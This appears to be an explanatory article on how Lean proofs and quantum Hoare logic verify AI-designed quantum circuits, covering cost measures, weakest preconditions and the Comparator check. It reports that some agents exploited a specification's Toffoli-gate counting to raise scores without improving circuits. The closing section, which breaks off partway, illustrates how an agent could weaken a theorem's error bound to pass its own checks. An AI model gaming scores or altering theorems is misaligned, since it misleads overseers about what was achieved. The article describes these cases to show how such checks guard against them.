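# Formal verification of the quantum circuits found by Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 agents

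## Quantum circuits, why they are hard to test, and what was announced

A quantum circuit is a program for a quantum computer. It is a fixed list of elementary operations that the machine carries out in order on a set of quantum bits. For many of the problems that scientists most want to solve, the known circuits are far too long for any existing machine, so much research goes into finding shorter ones on paper. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published more efficient circuits for five problems. Teams of AI agents had designed them. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, report that the agents also wrote a mathematical proof that each circuit does what the researchers asked, with a stated amount of computing resources, and that a program called Lean checked the proofs. For most of these circuits, a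 proof is the only full check available, because no computer, ordinary or quantum, can yet run them.

### Qubits, gates and work space

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the ordinary values and the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state, so a single measurement yields one bit and destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and n qubits have 2ⁿ.

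A gate changes the amplitudes by applying a unitary matrix, a square matrix U whose inverse is its conjugate transpose (U†U = I). This condition keeps the probabilities adding up to one and makes every gate reversible, so no gate can erase information. Because a matrix acts linearly, its effect on the ordinary values 0 and 1, including signs and phases, determines its effect on every superposition of them. For example, the Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate acts on two qubits and flips the second when the first is 1.

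Reversibility makes quantum programming awkward. An ordinary program looks at a value, decides what to do next, and overwrites variables it no longer needs. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) explains why a circuit working on a superposition can do none of this freely. It cannot inspect an intermediate value to choose a branch, so it must include and run the gates for every branch. It also cannot discard a temporary value and must instead uncompute it, usually by running the steps that produced it in reverse. The circuit stores temporary values in ancillas, extra work qubits that start in |0⟩ and must end in |0⟩.

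A circuit with one data qubit and one ancilla shows what goes wrong otherwise. Both qubits start in |0⟩, and the data qubit is written first.

1. A Hadamard gate on the data qubit gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.
2. A controlled-NOT copies the data value into the ancilla: (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.
3. A second controlled-NOT uncomputes the copy: (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.
4. A second Hadamard gate on the data qubit gives |00⟩.

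Measuring the data qubit at the end always gives 0. Without step 3, the final state is (|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2, and the same measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the copy left in the ancilla stops the two contributions to |1⟩ from cancelling.

The obvious check, feeding a plain 0 or 1 into the middle of the circuit, would miss this bug because the data qubit comes out unchanged with or without step 3. The error appears only with superpositions. A sound definition of "correct" must therefore require that the ancillas end in |0⟩, as Shirobokov and colleagues' definition does.

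### What a circuit costs

The qubits in today's machines are noisy and lose their state quickly. Error correction deals with this by spreading one dependable logical qubit over many physical ones. On an error-corrected machine, some gates need far fewer resources than others, and the usual way of measuring a circuit's resource use is based on that difference.

Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard and the controlled-NOT, need few resources on the type of machine Google assumes in its resource estimates, a flat grid of physical qubits running an error-correcting code called the surface code. The control software can account for these gates in its own records or merge them into measurements. But a circuit that starts with every qubit at zero and uses only Clifford gates offers no quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer can simulate it efficiently.

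Adding the T gate changes this. It multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), and together with the Clifford gates it can approximate any quantum computation to any desired accuracy. The surface code has no low-overhead way to apply a T gate directly to protected data, so the machine prepares a separate qubit in a special "magic state", purifies it, and uses it up to perform a single T gate. Preparing these states accounts for most of the computation's overhead, so circuit designers count T gates and ignore Clifford gates. They also use the Toffoli gate, a reversible AND that flips a third qubit when the first two are both 1, which Shirobokov and colleagues count as four T gates.

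For four of the five problems, they measure circuits by spacetime cost, Q·T, where Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment, including ancillas, and T is the total number of T gates. The new arcsine circuit uses 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, so its spacetime cost is 369,800.

The product Q·T has a physical justification. If a machine consumes magic states at a fixed rate, the number of T gates sets the running time and the number of qubits sets the size of the memory, so Q·T is roughly memory multiplied by time. The product also discourages reducing one number by greatly increasing the other. A designer who had to minimize only T gates could spread copies of a lookup table over an unlimited number of ancillas, while one who had to minimize only qubits could save a handful of them by recomputing the same values repeatedly. Under Q·T, the extra qubits or T gates count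 against the design.

Q·T can be misleading for other machines. A machine with many magic-state factories can apply T gates in parallel, so its running time depends on the T depth, the longest chain of T gates that must wait for one another, but the factories also take up space. Some proposed designs need fewer resources to store idle qubits than active ones, whereas Q·T counts every qubit equally throughout the run. Early machines will probably be limited more by qubits than by gates, so halving the qubits would help them more than halving the T gates, although either change halves Q·T.

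Shirobokov and colleagues discuss these limits and have a partial answer. All three of their scientific simulations need fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the baseline, the best earlier construction, so they improve on it under any measure that rises with both counts. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. For the enzyme problem, Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports a drop from 481 qubits to 333, a factor of 1.44. The total reduction is 2.49×, which leaves about 1.72× for the T gates. An engineer with too few qubits and plenty of time would care mostly about the reduction in qubits. Having fewer T gates also doesn't guarantee a lower T depth, because a circuit can lose T gates and still keep a long chain of them.

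Q·T is also defined only at the level of logical qubits. It leaves out the choice of error-correcting code, the routing of qubits around the chip and the physical layout, all of which affect what a real device would need.

### Why running the circuit is not an option

The direct way to test a circuit on an ordinary computer is to store all the amplitudes and update them gate by gate. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, but 50 qubits take about 18 million. The enzyme circuit, the smallest of the three scientific simulations, has 333 qubits, and a general state of that size has about 10¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the photochemistry problem, the particles occupy 5,616 qubits before the circuit adds any work space.

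Some circuits avoid this growth because of their special structure. Examples are circuits made only of Clifford gates and those built from a restricted gate set that Shirobokov and colleagues call kickmix. An ordinary computer can test kickmix circuits quickly even when they are large, but restricting the gates leaves fewer designs to choose from. The agents working on the arcsine function began with kickmix circuits, where checking a candidate took seconds.

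One can also test a small version of a large circuit, which catches many mistakes, and the agents were free to use simulation while they searched. But a register that is too narrow for the full problem may be wide enough in a ten-qubit version, and small rounding errors can add up to a significant error only after billions of gates. Passing a small test is therefore weak evidence that the full-size circuit is correct.

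Real quantum hardware cannot yet help test these circuits. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), the machines built so far have only hundreds to thousands of qubits. These are error-prone physical qubits, and each logical qubit requires many of them. Circuit length is also an obstacle. Researchers expect early error-corrected processors to manage roughly a million operations, while the enzyme circuit has about 1.3 billion T gates, calculated by dividing its spacetime cost by its 333 qubits.

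Quantum programs would be hard to debug even on a large, reliable quantum computer. Programmers usually find faults by stopping a program and looking at its variables. *QEDIA* (2026), a paper on verifying quantum programs, explains that this is hard to do because measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown state to examine the copy. There may also be no known correct answer to compare the output with. In the fusion problem, no classical method is both efficient and systematically improvable, which is why researchers want a quantum circuit.

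These difficulties have limited what automated tools could do. According to Gu and colleagues, circuit optimizers typically apply only rewriting rules known to preserve what the circuit does. The output is then correct if the input was, but the search stays close to the original circuit. An AI system that proposes a different construction needs another way to guarantee that its circuit is correct.

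### A test and a proof

A test covers the inputs that someone chose to try. A proof covers every input that its statement names.

Steps 2 and 3 of the small circuit above show the difference between testing and proof. To test whether two controlled-NOT gates in a row leave the qubits unchanged, one could prepare some states, apply the gates and check the results. But there are infinitely many states, so testing could never cover them all. The proof takes one line of algebra. The controlled-NOT matrix multiplied by itself is the identity matrix, so the pair of gates leaves every two-qubit state unchanged. The pair also does nothing in a circuit with 5,000 other qubits, because the gates don't act on them.

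Proofs avoid the 2ⁿ problem by establishing what each block of gates does in general and then combining the blocks, without writing out the amplitudes. A proof's length therefore depends on how complicated the design is, and can stay manageable even when the number of amplitudes is enormous. Combining the blocks requires exact rules, which for the Google circuits come from a system called quantum Hoare logic.

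Some circuits can be tested on every input, which narrows the gap between testing and proof. The arcsine circuit takes a 25-bit number, so it has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible inputs, and a fast simulator could try them all. Because the circuit acts linearly, a check of every input that included the phases and ancillas would also cover superpositions. A 5,616-qubit register has too many possible values to check this way.

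Proofs written by people contain mistakes, and long proofs written by AI agents could contain many. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, can catch these mistakes. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from what came before under a fixed set of rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how elegant it is. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement.

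That statement is the specification, a Lean file in which researchers define what the circuit must do and how to count its cost. In the fusion problem, the circuit must reproduce how one alpha particle and 218 electrons evolve over time among 216 fixed protons. The exact evolution is the operator e^(−iHt), where t is the time and H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator for the system's energy. The circuit may deviate from e^(−iHt) by at most 10⁻², and it must return its ancillas to |0⟩. The researchers leave gaps for the answer, marked with Lean's placeholder `sorry`. The agents fill in the number of ancillas, the circuit, its claimed cost, and proofs that the circuit is correct and costs no more than claimed. A separate tool, the Comparator, then confirms that the agents have not altered the problem.

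Each proof covers only the inputs that its statement names. The fusion specification requires correct behavior only on states that are antisymmetric under the exchange of electrons with the same spin, because no others occur in nature. Much of the circuit's saving comes from not having to handle other states correctly. The photochemistry specification requires correct behavior on all states, including ones that no molecule could be in. Shirobokov and colleagues kept it that way to match the earlier work they compare against, and they note that agents cannot optimize beyond the specification they receive.

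A specification can also fail to capture what its writers meant. During the project, some agents found ways to exploit how a specification counted Toffoli gates, improving a circuit's official score without making the circuit any better. The proofs were valid but the specification was wrong, so the researchers and teams revised it. Formal verification reduces how much people have to check by hand, but they still have to read the specification carefully.

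### The announcement

The paper is dated 10 November 2026. Three of its co-authors announced the work publicly on DeepMind's blog on 23 November, in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026). Google has put its Lean library, the specifications and the verified circuits in an open GitHub repository, so anyone with Lean can rerun the checks.

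All the large-scale searches used Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of Google's Gemini 4 language model. Researchers wrote the specifications and launched separate teams of agents with general instructions to reduce the resources the circuits needed, leaving the agents to come up with the ideas. The teams shared verified results through a wiki and criticized one another's proposals in an online forum every four hours.

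| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function, used to load numbers into quantum states | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290× |
| Parallel Grover search, for finding marked items in a list | best published method for each setting, in expected rounds of queries | varies with the setting | up to 1.22× to find one item, up to 2.57× to find all |
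| Fusion: how hydrogen fuel slows an alpha particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry: motion of electrons and nuclei in C₂₃H₂₀N₃O | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Enzyme energies: cytochrome P450, which breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |

The results are measured in Q·T, except for Grover search, which is measured by the expected number of rounds in which the algorithm consults the list. This count excludes gates, so the search result is not directly comparable with the other four.

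The size of each reduction depends on the baseline, and the researchers were fairly strict in setting theirs. The best published figure for the enzyme problem was 2.26 × 10¹². Before comparing, they applied later improvements from the literature, which roughly halved that figure, and adjusted the result slightly to fit their task. Using the published figure would have given about a fivefold reduction instead of two and a half. The arcsine baseline is older and less precise, with an error of about 10⁻⁶, while the new circuit's error is guaranteed to be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The 290× reduction therefore understates the gain over the older construction, though it also reflects how much room for improvement that construction had.

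The published figures for this work differ, even within the paper. Its abstract gives 2.55× for search and 11× for fusion, while its closing discussion gives 2.57× and 11.8×. The section on the fusion circuit gives 10.9×, with 4,374 qubits and a cost of 4.98 × 10¹⁴. Radar Digital reports that the announcement gives 11.8× and 4,338 qubits for fusion. The table uses the higher figures, and its new cost for fusion is the baseline divided by 11.8.

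The simulations are still too large for the first error-corrected machines. Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with two rough stages of future hardware. A machine at the first stage would have about 1,000 logical qubits and could perform a billion T gates, while one at the second would have about 10,000 and could perform a hundred billion. The enzyme circuit's requirements are close to the smaller machine's capacity. A single run of the fusion circuit needs roughly a hundred billion T gates, and the full calculation of how the fuel slows the particle takes 500 runs.

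## How a quantum program is proved correct in Lean

Before Lean can check a claim about a quantum circuit, someone has to define in Lean what a quantum program is, what running it does, and what counts as a correct result. Shirobokov and colleagues built these definitions on two existing libraries. Mathlib, the community library of mathematics for Lean, supplies the linear algebra, and Lean-QuantumInfo, part of the physics library Physlib, supplies the core objects of quantum information. The researchers took their language for quantum programs and the rules for reasoning about them from quantum Hoare logic, which extends a method for checking ordinary programs.

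### Conditions before and after a program

Hoare logic, which dates from 1969, describes a program by a triple {P} S {Q}, where S is the program, P is a condition on the variables before it runs and Q is a condition on them afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true. Under "partial correctness", a triple is true if Q holds at the end of every run that starts with P true and finishes, so a program that never finishes satisfies any triple. "Total correctness" also requires every run that starts with P true to finish.

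Proofs usually work backwards from the goal. If x := x + 1 has to end with x > 5, replacing x by x + 1 in the goal gives x + 1 > 5, or x > 4. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the goal. The condition x > 10 would also guarantee it, but it needlessly rules out starting values such as 7. In a longer program, the weakest precondition of the last command becomes the goal for the command before it, and so on back to the start. To prove {P} S {Q}, it is then enough to show that P implies the weakest precondition of the whole program.

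### Conditions that hold to a degree

A quantum state can partly satisfy a condition. For example, a qubit in the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 is neither 0 nor 1, and measuring it gives 0 half the time. Quantum Hoare logic therefore replaces "true" and "false" with a number between 0 and 1.

This number is computed from the state's density operator, a matrix ρ. For a state |ψ⟩, ρ is |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, the column of amplitudes multiplied by its conjugate transpose. If the state is random, ρ is the average of the possible states' matrices, weighted by the states' probabilities. The trace of ρ, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 1.

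A condition is also a matrix, an observable M between the zero matrix and the identity matrix I in the Löwner order, where A ≤ B means that ⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩ ≤ ⟨ψ|B|ψ⟩ for every state |ψ⟩. The state ρ satisfies M to degree tr(Mρ). For example, the condition "the qubit is 0" is the matrix |0⟩⟨0|, and |+⟩ satisfies it to degree 1/2. Every state satisfies I to degree 1 and the zero matrix to degree 0.

A simpler logic could keep conditions true or false by checking only whether a state lies in a chosen subspace. Feng and Ying (2020), in *Quantum Hoare logic with classical variables*, explain that such a logic cannot verify an algorithm that succeeds only with a certain probability, as many quantum algorithms do. They also point out that tr(Mρ) is the average result of a physical measurement, so an experimenter could estimate it from many copies of the state.

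A quantum triple is true if, for every starting state, the final state satisfies the postcondition at least as well as the starting state satisfied the precondition. If the precondition is a constant p, the triple means that the final state satisfies the postcondition with probability at least p. Feng and Ying state the correctness of Grover's search algorithm this way, with the algorithm's success probability as the precondition and the requirement that the output be one of the marked items as the postcondition.

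### Adding ordinary variables

Practical quantum programs measure some qubits partway through, save the results in ordinary variables and use them to decide what to do next. Feng and Ying describe the state of the qubits and variables together with a function Δ, called a classical-quantum state. For each possible assignment σ of values to the variables, Δ(σ) is a matrix. Its trace is the probability that the variables have those values, and dividing the matrix by its trace gives the state of the qubits in that case.

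For example, suppose a program measures a qubit in the state |+⟩ and stores the result in x. Then Δ is ½|0⟩⟨0| for x = 0 and ½|1⟩⟨1| for x = 1. The traces add up to 1 here. In general they add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes.

When the function Δ describes the state, mixtures that no measurement can tell apart are equal by definition, so the logic needs no extra rules to treat them as equal. A list of the possible pairs of variable values and qubit states, with their probabilities, would need such rules because different lists can describe the same physical situation. For example, an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and an even mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩ are different lists, but both have the density operator ½I, so no measurement can tell them apart.

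A condition on such a state is a classical-quantum assertion Θ, which gives an observable Θ(σ) for each assignment σ. The overall degree to which Δ satisfies Θ is the expectation

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] = Σ_σ tr(Θ(σ) Δ(σ)).

The assertion "x agrees with the qubit" is |0⟩⟨0| for x = 0, |1⟩⟨1| for x = 1 and zero for any other x. In the example, its expectation is ½ + ½ = 1, so x is certain to agree with the qubit.

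If ⟦P⟧(Δ) is the state after running program P from Δ, the triple {Θ} P {Ψ} has an exact definition:

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] ≤ E[⟦P⟧(Δ) ⊨ Ψ] for every Δ.

### The commands and their preconditions

The programming language in the DeepMind library has nine constructs. The table lists each construct's effect and its weakest precondition for a goal Ψ. Each possible measurement result o has a matrix M_o. For an ordinary measurement of one qubit, the matrices are |0⟩⟨0| and |1⟩⟨1|.

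| Command | Effect | Weakest precondition at σ |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | does nothing | Ψ(σ) |
| Abort | never finishes | 0 |
| Assign x := e | gives x the value of e | Ψ(σ with x set to e) |
| Reset | sets every qubit to 0 | top-left entry of Ψ(σ), times I |
| Apply U | changes ρ to UρU† | U†Ψ(σ)U |
| x := measure | measures and stores the result o in x | Σ_o M_o† Ψ(σ with x set to o) M_o |
| P₁ ; P₂ | runs P₁, then P₂ | that of P₁, taking the precondition of P₂ as its goal |
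| If b then P₁ else P₂ | runs one of the two | that of P₁ where b is true, that of P₂ where b is false |
| While b do P | repeats P as long as b is true | limit of Ψ₀, Ψ₁, Ψ₂, … |

The assignment rule is the same substitution as in the x > 5 example. The reset rule produces a multiple of I because the qubits' earlier state no longer matters. A reset sets every qubit to 0, and the top-left entry of Ψ(σ) is the degree to which the all-0 state satisfies the goal.

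A loop may run any number of times, so its precondition is defined as the limit of a sequence of approximations Ψₙ, starting with Ψ₀ = 0. Where the loop condition b is false, Ψₙ₊₁ equals the goal Ψ, since the loop stops there. Where b is true, Ψₙ₊₁ equals the precondition of one pass through the loop with Ψₙ as the goal. Ψₙ counts only runs that finish in fewer than n passes. Allowing more passes can only raise the guarantee, so the sequence never decreases, and its limit covers every run that finishes.

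### Why reasoning backwards is sound

The rules in the last column would be useless if they disagreed with what the commands do. A duality theorem rules this out. For every program P, state Δ and goal Ψ,

E[Δ ⊨ wp(P, Ψ)] = E[⟦P⟧(Δ) ⊨ Ψ],

where wp(P, Ψ) is the weakest precondition. Evaluating the precondition before the run gives exactly the same number as running the program and evaluating the goal afterwards.

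For a gate U, the theorem holds because moving the last matrix of a product to the front does not change the trace, so tr(U†MUρ) = tr(MUρU†). The gate changes the condition M on the left side and the state ρ on the right. The proof for whole programs establishes the equality for each basic command in this way, then shows that sequences, branches and loops preserve it.

The theorem turns a claim about running a program into an inequality between matrices. By definition, {Θ} P {Ψ} compares the precondition before the run with the goal after it. Duality replaces the goal after the run with wp(P, Ψ) before the run, so both sides concern the same state. The triple is therefore true exactly when Θ(σ) ≤ wp(P, Ψ)(σ) for every state σ. This makes wp(P, Ψ) the largest valid precondition in the Löwner order. "Largest" here means the same as "weakest", because a larger matrix is easier for a state to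 satisfy.

Shirobokov and colleagues proved the duality theorem in Lean, and a wrong precondition rule would have made that proof fail, so a reader doesn't have to trust the rules. A person still has to check the definitions of what the commands do, as with any specification. If the library had defined a gate's effect incorrectly, Lean would still have accepted proofs based on that definition, but they wouldn't have described a real quantum computer.

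### A worked example

The following program resets a qubit, applies a Hadamard gate H and measures, and it repeats these steps until the result is 0.

```
x := 1
while x ≠ 0:
    reset the qubit
    apply H
    x := measure the qubit
```

The goal is to finish with x = 0 and the qubit in the state |0⟩. The assertion Ψ that expresses this goal is |0⟩⟨0| for x = 0 and zero for every other x.

Ψ₀ is zero everywhere. Ψ₁ covers only runs that leave the loop immediately, so it is |0⟩⟨0| for x = 0 and still zero for x ≠ 0. Working backwards through a single pass of the loop, with Ψ₁ as the goal, gives Ψ₂ for x ≠ 0.

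1. **Measurement.** The result 0 leads to the goal |0⟩⟨0| and the result 1 leads to zero. The rule gives |0⟩⟨0|.
2. **Hadamard gate.** H|0⟩⟨0|H is |+⟩⟨+|.
3. **Reset.** The top-left entry of |+⟩⟨+| is ½, so the precondition is ½I.

A run limited to one pass thus succeeds with probability ½, whatever the qubit's initial state. For Ψ₃, there is time for a second pass after the result 1, so that result now leads to success with probability ½ instead of zero. The measurement rule gives |0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1|, the Hadamard gate turns this into |+⟩⟨+| + ½|−⟩⟨−|, and the reset gives ½ + ¼ = ¾.

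Each further round changes the guarantee from p to ½ + p/2, so its values are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. If the program may make k passes, the guarantee is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows. The precondition of the loop is therefore I when x ≠ 0. The command x := 1 makes x nonzero, so the precondition of the whole program is I for every starting state. An endless series of 1s is possible but has probability zero.

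Some loops finish with probability less than 1. *Hoare Logic for Quantum Programs* (Ying, 2009) gives the example of a loop that measures a qubit and, if the result is 1, applies a gate that only flips the sign of |1⟩ before measuring again. The gate doesn't change the measurement result, so after the first 1, every later result is also 1. The preconditions settle at |0⟩⟨0|, so a qubit that starts in α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ finishes with probability |α|² and otherwise loops forever. Partial correctness would count the endless runs as successes, but the DeepMind library proves only total correctness, which counts them as failures.

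Loops of this kind can save T gates. A repeat-until-success circuit runs an operation that uses few T gates but sometimes fails, measures an ancilla to check whether it worked, and repeats the operation if it didn't. In an example from *QEDIA*, the probability that all N attempts fail is at most 1/4ᴺ.

### Stating that the ancillas end clean

A circuit is often a subroutine of a larger one, where it has to apply some unitary U to its target qubits and return its ancillas to |0⟩. The library's definition of this property uses a whole family of triples, one for each observable M on the full set of qubits. Let Π be the matrix that keeps the part of a state in which every ancilla is 0 and removes the rest. The property is

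{Π U†MU Π} P {Π M Π} for every M.

Here the precondition measures how well the state would satisfy M if U were applied to it, provided the ancillas start clean. The postcondition measures how well the program's output satisfies M with clean ancillas. The triple requires the program to do at least as well as U.

A program that does at least as well as U on every observable must produce exactly the same state as U. If M is an observable, so is I − M, and the program must do at least as well as U on both. After applying U to a clean input, the degrees for M and I − M add up to 1, and for the program's output they add up to at most 1. If the program did better than U on M, it would have to do worse on I − M, which the property forbids. So the degrees are equal for every M, and two states that agree on every observable are the same state. Because the output's two degrees also add up to 1, the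 program finishes and leaves its ancillas clean with certainty.

The definition detects the missing uncomputation described earlier. If U is the identity but the subroutine leaves a copy of the data qubit in the ancilla, then starting from |+⟩ with a clean ancilla, it ends in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. For M = I, the precondition has degree 1, but measuring the ancilla gives 0 with probability 1/2, so the postcondition has degree 1/2 and the triple is false.

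A different bug shows why M has to range over every observable. If the subroutine flips the sign of |1⟩, any observable that depends only on whether the qubit is 0 or 1 is satisfied to the same degree before and after. Checking |+⟩⟨+| reveals the bug, because the input |+⟩ satisfies it to degree 1 and the output |−⟩ satisfies it to degree 0.

There are infinitely many observables, and on a large register each one is a very large matrix. Ying (2024) warns in *A Practical Quantum Hoare Logic with Classical Variables, I* that the matrix calculations can make this style of logic impractical for large programs. The clean-ancilla property avoids this problem because it is stated with M as a variable, not as a specific matrix.

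Density operators don't include an overall phase, so the property holds for −U whenever it holds for U. The sign makes no difference when the subroutine runs on its own. It would matter if a larger circuit ran the subroutine only when another qubit is 1, and that controlled version would need its own proof.

### Counting the cost

The library proves a circuit's resource use in two ways. For circuits without loops, it adds up the gates. Lean represents such a circuit as a sequence of basic gates of nine kinds, which include the Clifford gates, the T gate, the swap and the Toffoli gate. The library counts each kind separately, so a specification can set its own weights, for example by counting T gates and ignoring Clifford gates. The number of qubits is part of the circuit's type, the label Lean uses for what kind of object it is.

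Circuits may also measure qubits and branch on the results. Measurements add nothing to the gate count, and a branch adds the count of whichever side has more gates. If a circuit uses four T gates after the result 1 and none after the result 0, the count is four, even if the result is 1 only half the time. The total is an upper limit for any run, and it is the T in Q·T.

This method gives no finite total for the Hadamard loop above, because the number of passes has no upper limit. For programs with loops, the library computes an expected cost. The specification assigns a weight to each basic command, which is multiplied by the probability that the program reaches that command. Each side of a branch therefore contributes in proportion to its probability, so the branch with four T gates would have an expected cost of two.

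To count Hadamard gates in the example, one gives H a weight of 1 and every other command a weight of 0. The program always makes the first pass, makes the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of Hadamard gates is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The library defines the cost of a loop as the limit of these partial sums, and it allows infinity as a value so that the limit always exists. It also has a proved shortcut that bounds the cost of a loop by the cost of one pass multiplied by the expected number of passes. An expected cost is an average, so a single run can exceed it. Here one run in eight needs more than three Hadamard gates.

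For parallel Grover search, the specification gives a weight of 1 to each round of queries to the list and 0 to everything else. Other specifications can require a growth rate instead of a number, usually in the form c·Nᵃ for an input of size N. They rank solutions by the exponent a, then by the constant c, so 100·N^0.5 ranks ahead of 2·N because it is smaller once N is large enough.

Earlier frameworks focused on correctness. In the DeepMind specifications, the correctness theorem and the cost theorem refer to the same circuit, so a team couldn't prove one circuit correct and then claim the cost of another.

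### Where the logic came from

Ellie D'Hondt and Prakash Panangaden proposed using observables as conditions on quantum programs, and they defined quantum weakest preconditions in 2006. *On Quantum Programming Languages* (2024) traces the work of Mingsheng Ying's research group back to that idea. Ying's logic, which appeared as a preprint in 2009 and in a journal in 2011, was the first for quantum programs to be both sound and relatively complete. Soundness means that every provable triple is true. Relative completeness means that every true triple can be proved, given the necessary facts about matrices.

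Ying's programs had only quantum variables, so even a loop counter had to be quantum, and an integer counter needed a variable with infinitely many possible values. Feng and Ying avoided this by adding ordinary variables in a 2021 journal paper. They used their logic to verify all of Shor's factoring algorithm by hand. The DeepMind library follows their version.

Other researchers had already put parts of this theory into proof checkers:

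- QHLProver (2019) implements Ying's purely quantum logic in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker older than Lean.
- SQIR (2021) verifies circuits made of unitary gates in the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq.
- CoqQ (2023), also in Rocq, covers quantum programs with loops but has no ordinary variables.
- *Qafny* (2022) is another verifier for quantum programs.

According to *QEDIA*, whose own Lean library appeared in October 2026, earlier verifiers allow classical and quantum data to interact only in restricted ways.

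### What the DeepMind library changes

Feng and Ying allow many named quantum variables, and two assertions may concern different variables. The DeepMind library puts all the qubits into a single register, so all assertions concern the same qubits and are easier to compare. However, a gate on two qubits has to be extended explicitly to an operation on the whole register. The researchers leave support for several named quantum variables to future work.

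A program has only finitely many ordinary variables, all of them integers. The library has no command for choosing a random value, but a program can still produce a random bit by measuring a qubit in the state |+⟩.

Writing the theory in Lean exposed a subtler problem with how Feng and Ying define assertions. For each value an assertion can take, they require a classical formula that describes the set of assignments on which it takes that value. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that if "formula" means a first-order formula, the limit of an increasing sequence of assertions may not be an assertion. The precondition of a loop is such a limit, so some loops could have no precondition. The library avoids this by allowing any condition on the variables that Lean can express.

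The researchers also had to write their own tools for calculating preconditions. Lean's vcgen tool works through a program and produces its proof obligations, the mathematical facts that remain to be proved. Vcgen and Loom, a separate framework that does similar work, both require the conditions to form a complete lattice. This is an ordering in which every collection of conditions has a least upper bound (the smallest condition above them all) and a greatest lower bound (the largest condition below them all). Unlike true-or-false conditions, quantum conditions don't form a complete lattice.

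The failure occurs even on a single qubit, where the observables A = ¼|0⟩⟨0| and B = ¼|1⟩⟨1| have no least upper bound. Both lie below ¼I, so a least upper bound would also have to lie below ¼I. Its diagonal entries would have to be at least ¼ for it to lie above A and B, and the only matrix that meets both requirements is ¼I itself. But the observable with ½ in both diagonal positions and 0.3 in both off-diagonal positions also lies above A and B, and it does not lie above ¼I, because the state |−⟩ satisfies it to degree 0.2 and ¼I to degree 0.25.

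Loops don't need a complete lattice, because their preconditions form an increasing sequence, and an increasing sequence of observables always has a least upper bound. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore built their calculus from scratch on this weaker property. The obstacle comes from using observables as conditions, so Lean's generators can still be used for some work on quantum algorithms. The blog post *Quantum Algorithms in Lean* uses mvcgen, a similar Lean tool, to verify textbook quantum algorithms written as programs that query an oracle.

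## How the agents' proofs were checked

Quantum Hoare logic determines what a proof about a circuit has to establish, but someone still has to confirm that a given file contains such a proof. AI agents wrote the files for the Google circuits. They could edit everything in their workspace and were told to reduce the resources the circuits needed, so Shirobokov and colleagues made sure the agents could not alter the final check.

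### The specification file

Each search began with a specification in which a researcher had marked the gaps with `sorry`. Lean gives only a warning for a `sorry`, so the file compiles before anyone has solved the problem.

The documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool that later checks the agents' work, has a very small example:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
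```

The first line requires a natural number, and the second requires a proof that it is greater than 37. A valid answer sets `large` to 38 and proves the theorem with `decide`, a Lean command that checks simple facts by calculation. The quantum specifications work the same way, with the circuit and its claimed cost in place of `large`. The agents choose the circuit, which must meet conditions the researchers set.

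The other definitions in the file are complete, and the agents may not change them. In the fusion problem, these definitions include the Hamiltonian, the electron states that the circuit must handle and the formula for the cost. The researchers freeze the file by tying it to a snapshot of the code repository, so every team works on the same problem.

### From a prompt to a submission

Each researcher set up a separate team. Some used a single agent that kept revising one circuit. Others used a hierarchy in which different agents designed subroutines, analyzed errors and wrote Lean proofs. The researchers put their knowledge of physics into the specification and did not steer the agents during a run.

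The agents could work informally while searching for circuits, and they derived formulas in ordinary language, simulated small cases, ran numerical optimizers and used remote computing clusters. Rough resource estimates helped a team decide which designs were worth proving but did not count toward the official result. To submit a circuit, a team had to complete every missing part of the specification, including both proofs.

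A file that compiles in an agent's workspace is weak evidence that the agent has found a better circuit. Lean's editor shows a double blue check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the mark applies only to the statement and definitions in that copy of the file. Shirobokov and colleagues list several ways an agent could pass its own checks without finding a better circuit. The examples here are illustrations, not reported incidents.

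- **Weakening the theorem.** An agent could change the permitted error from 10⁻² to 10². By the usual measure, two unitary operators never differ by more than 2, so a circuit that did nothing would pass.
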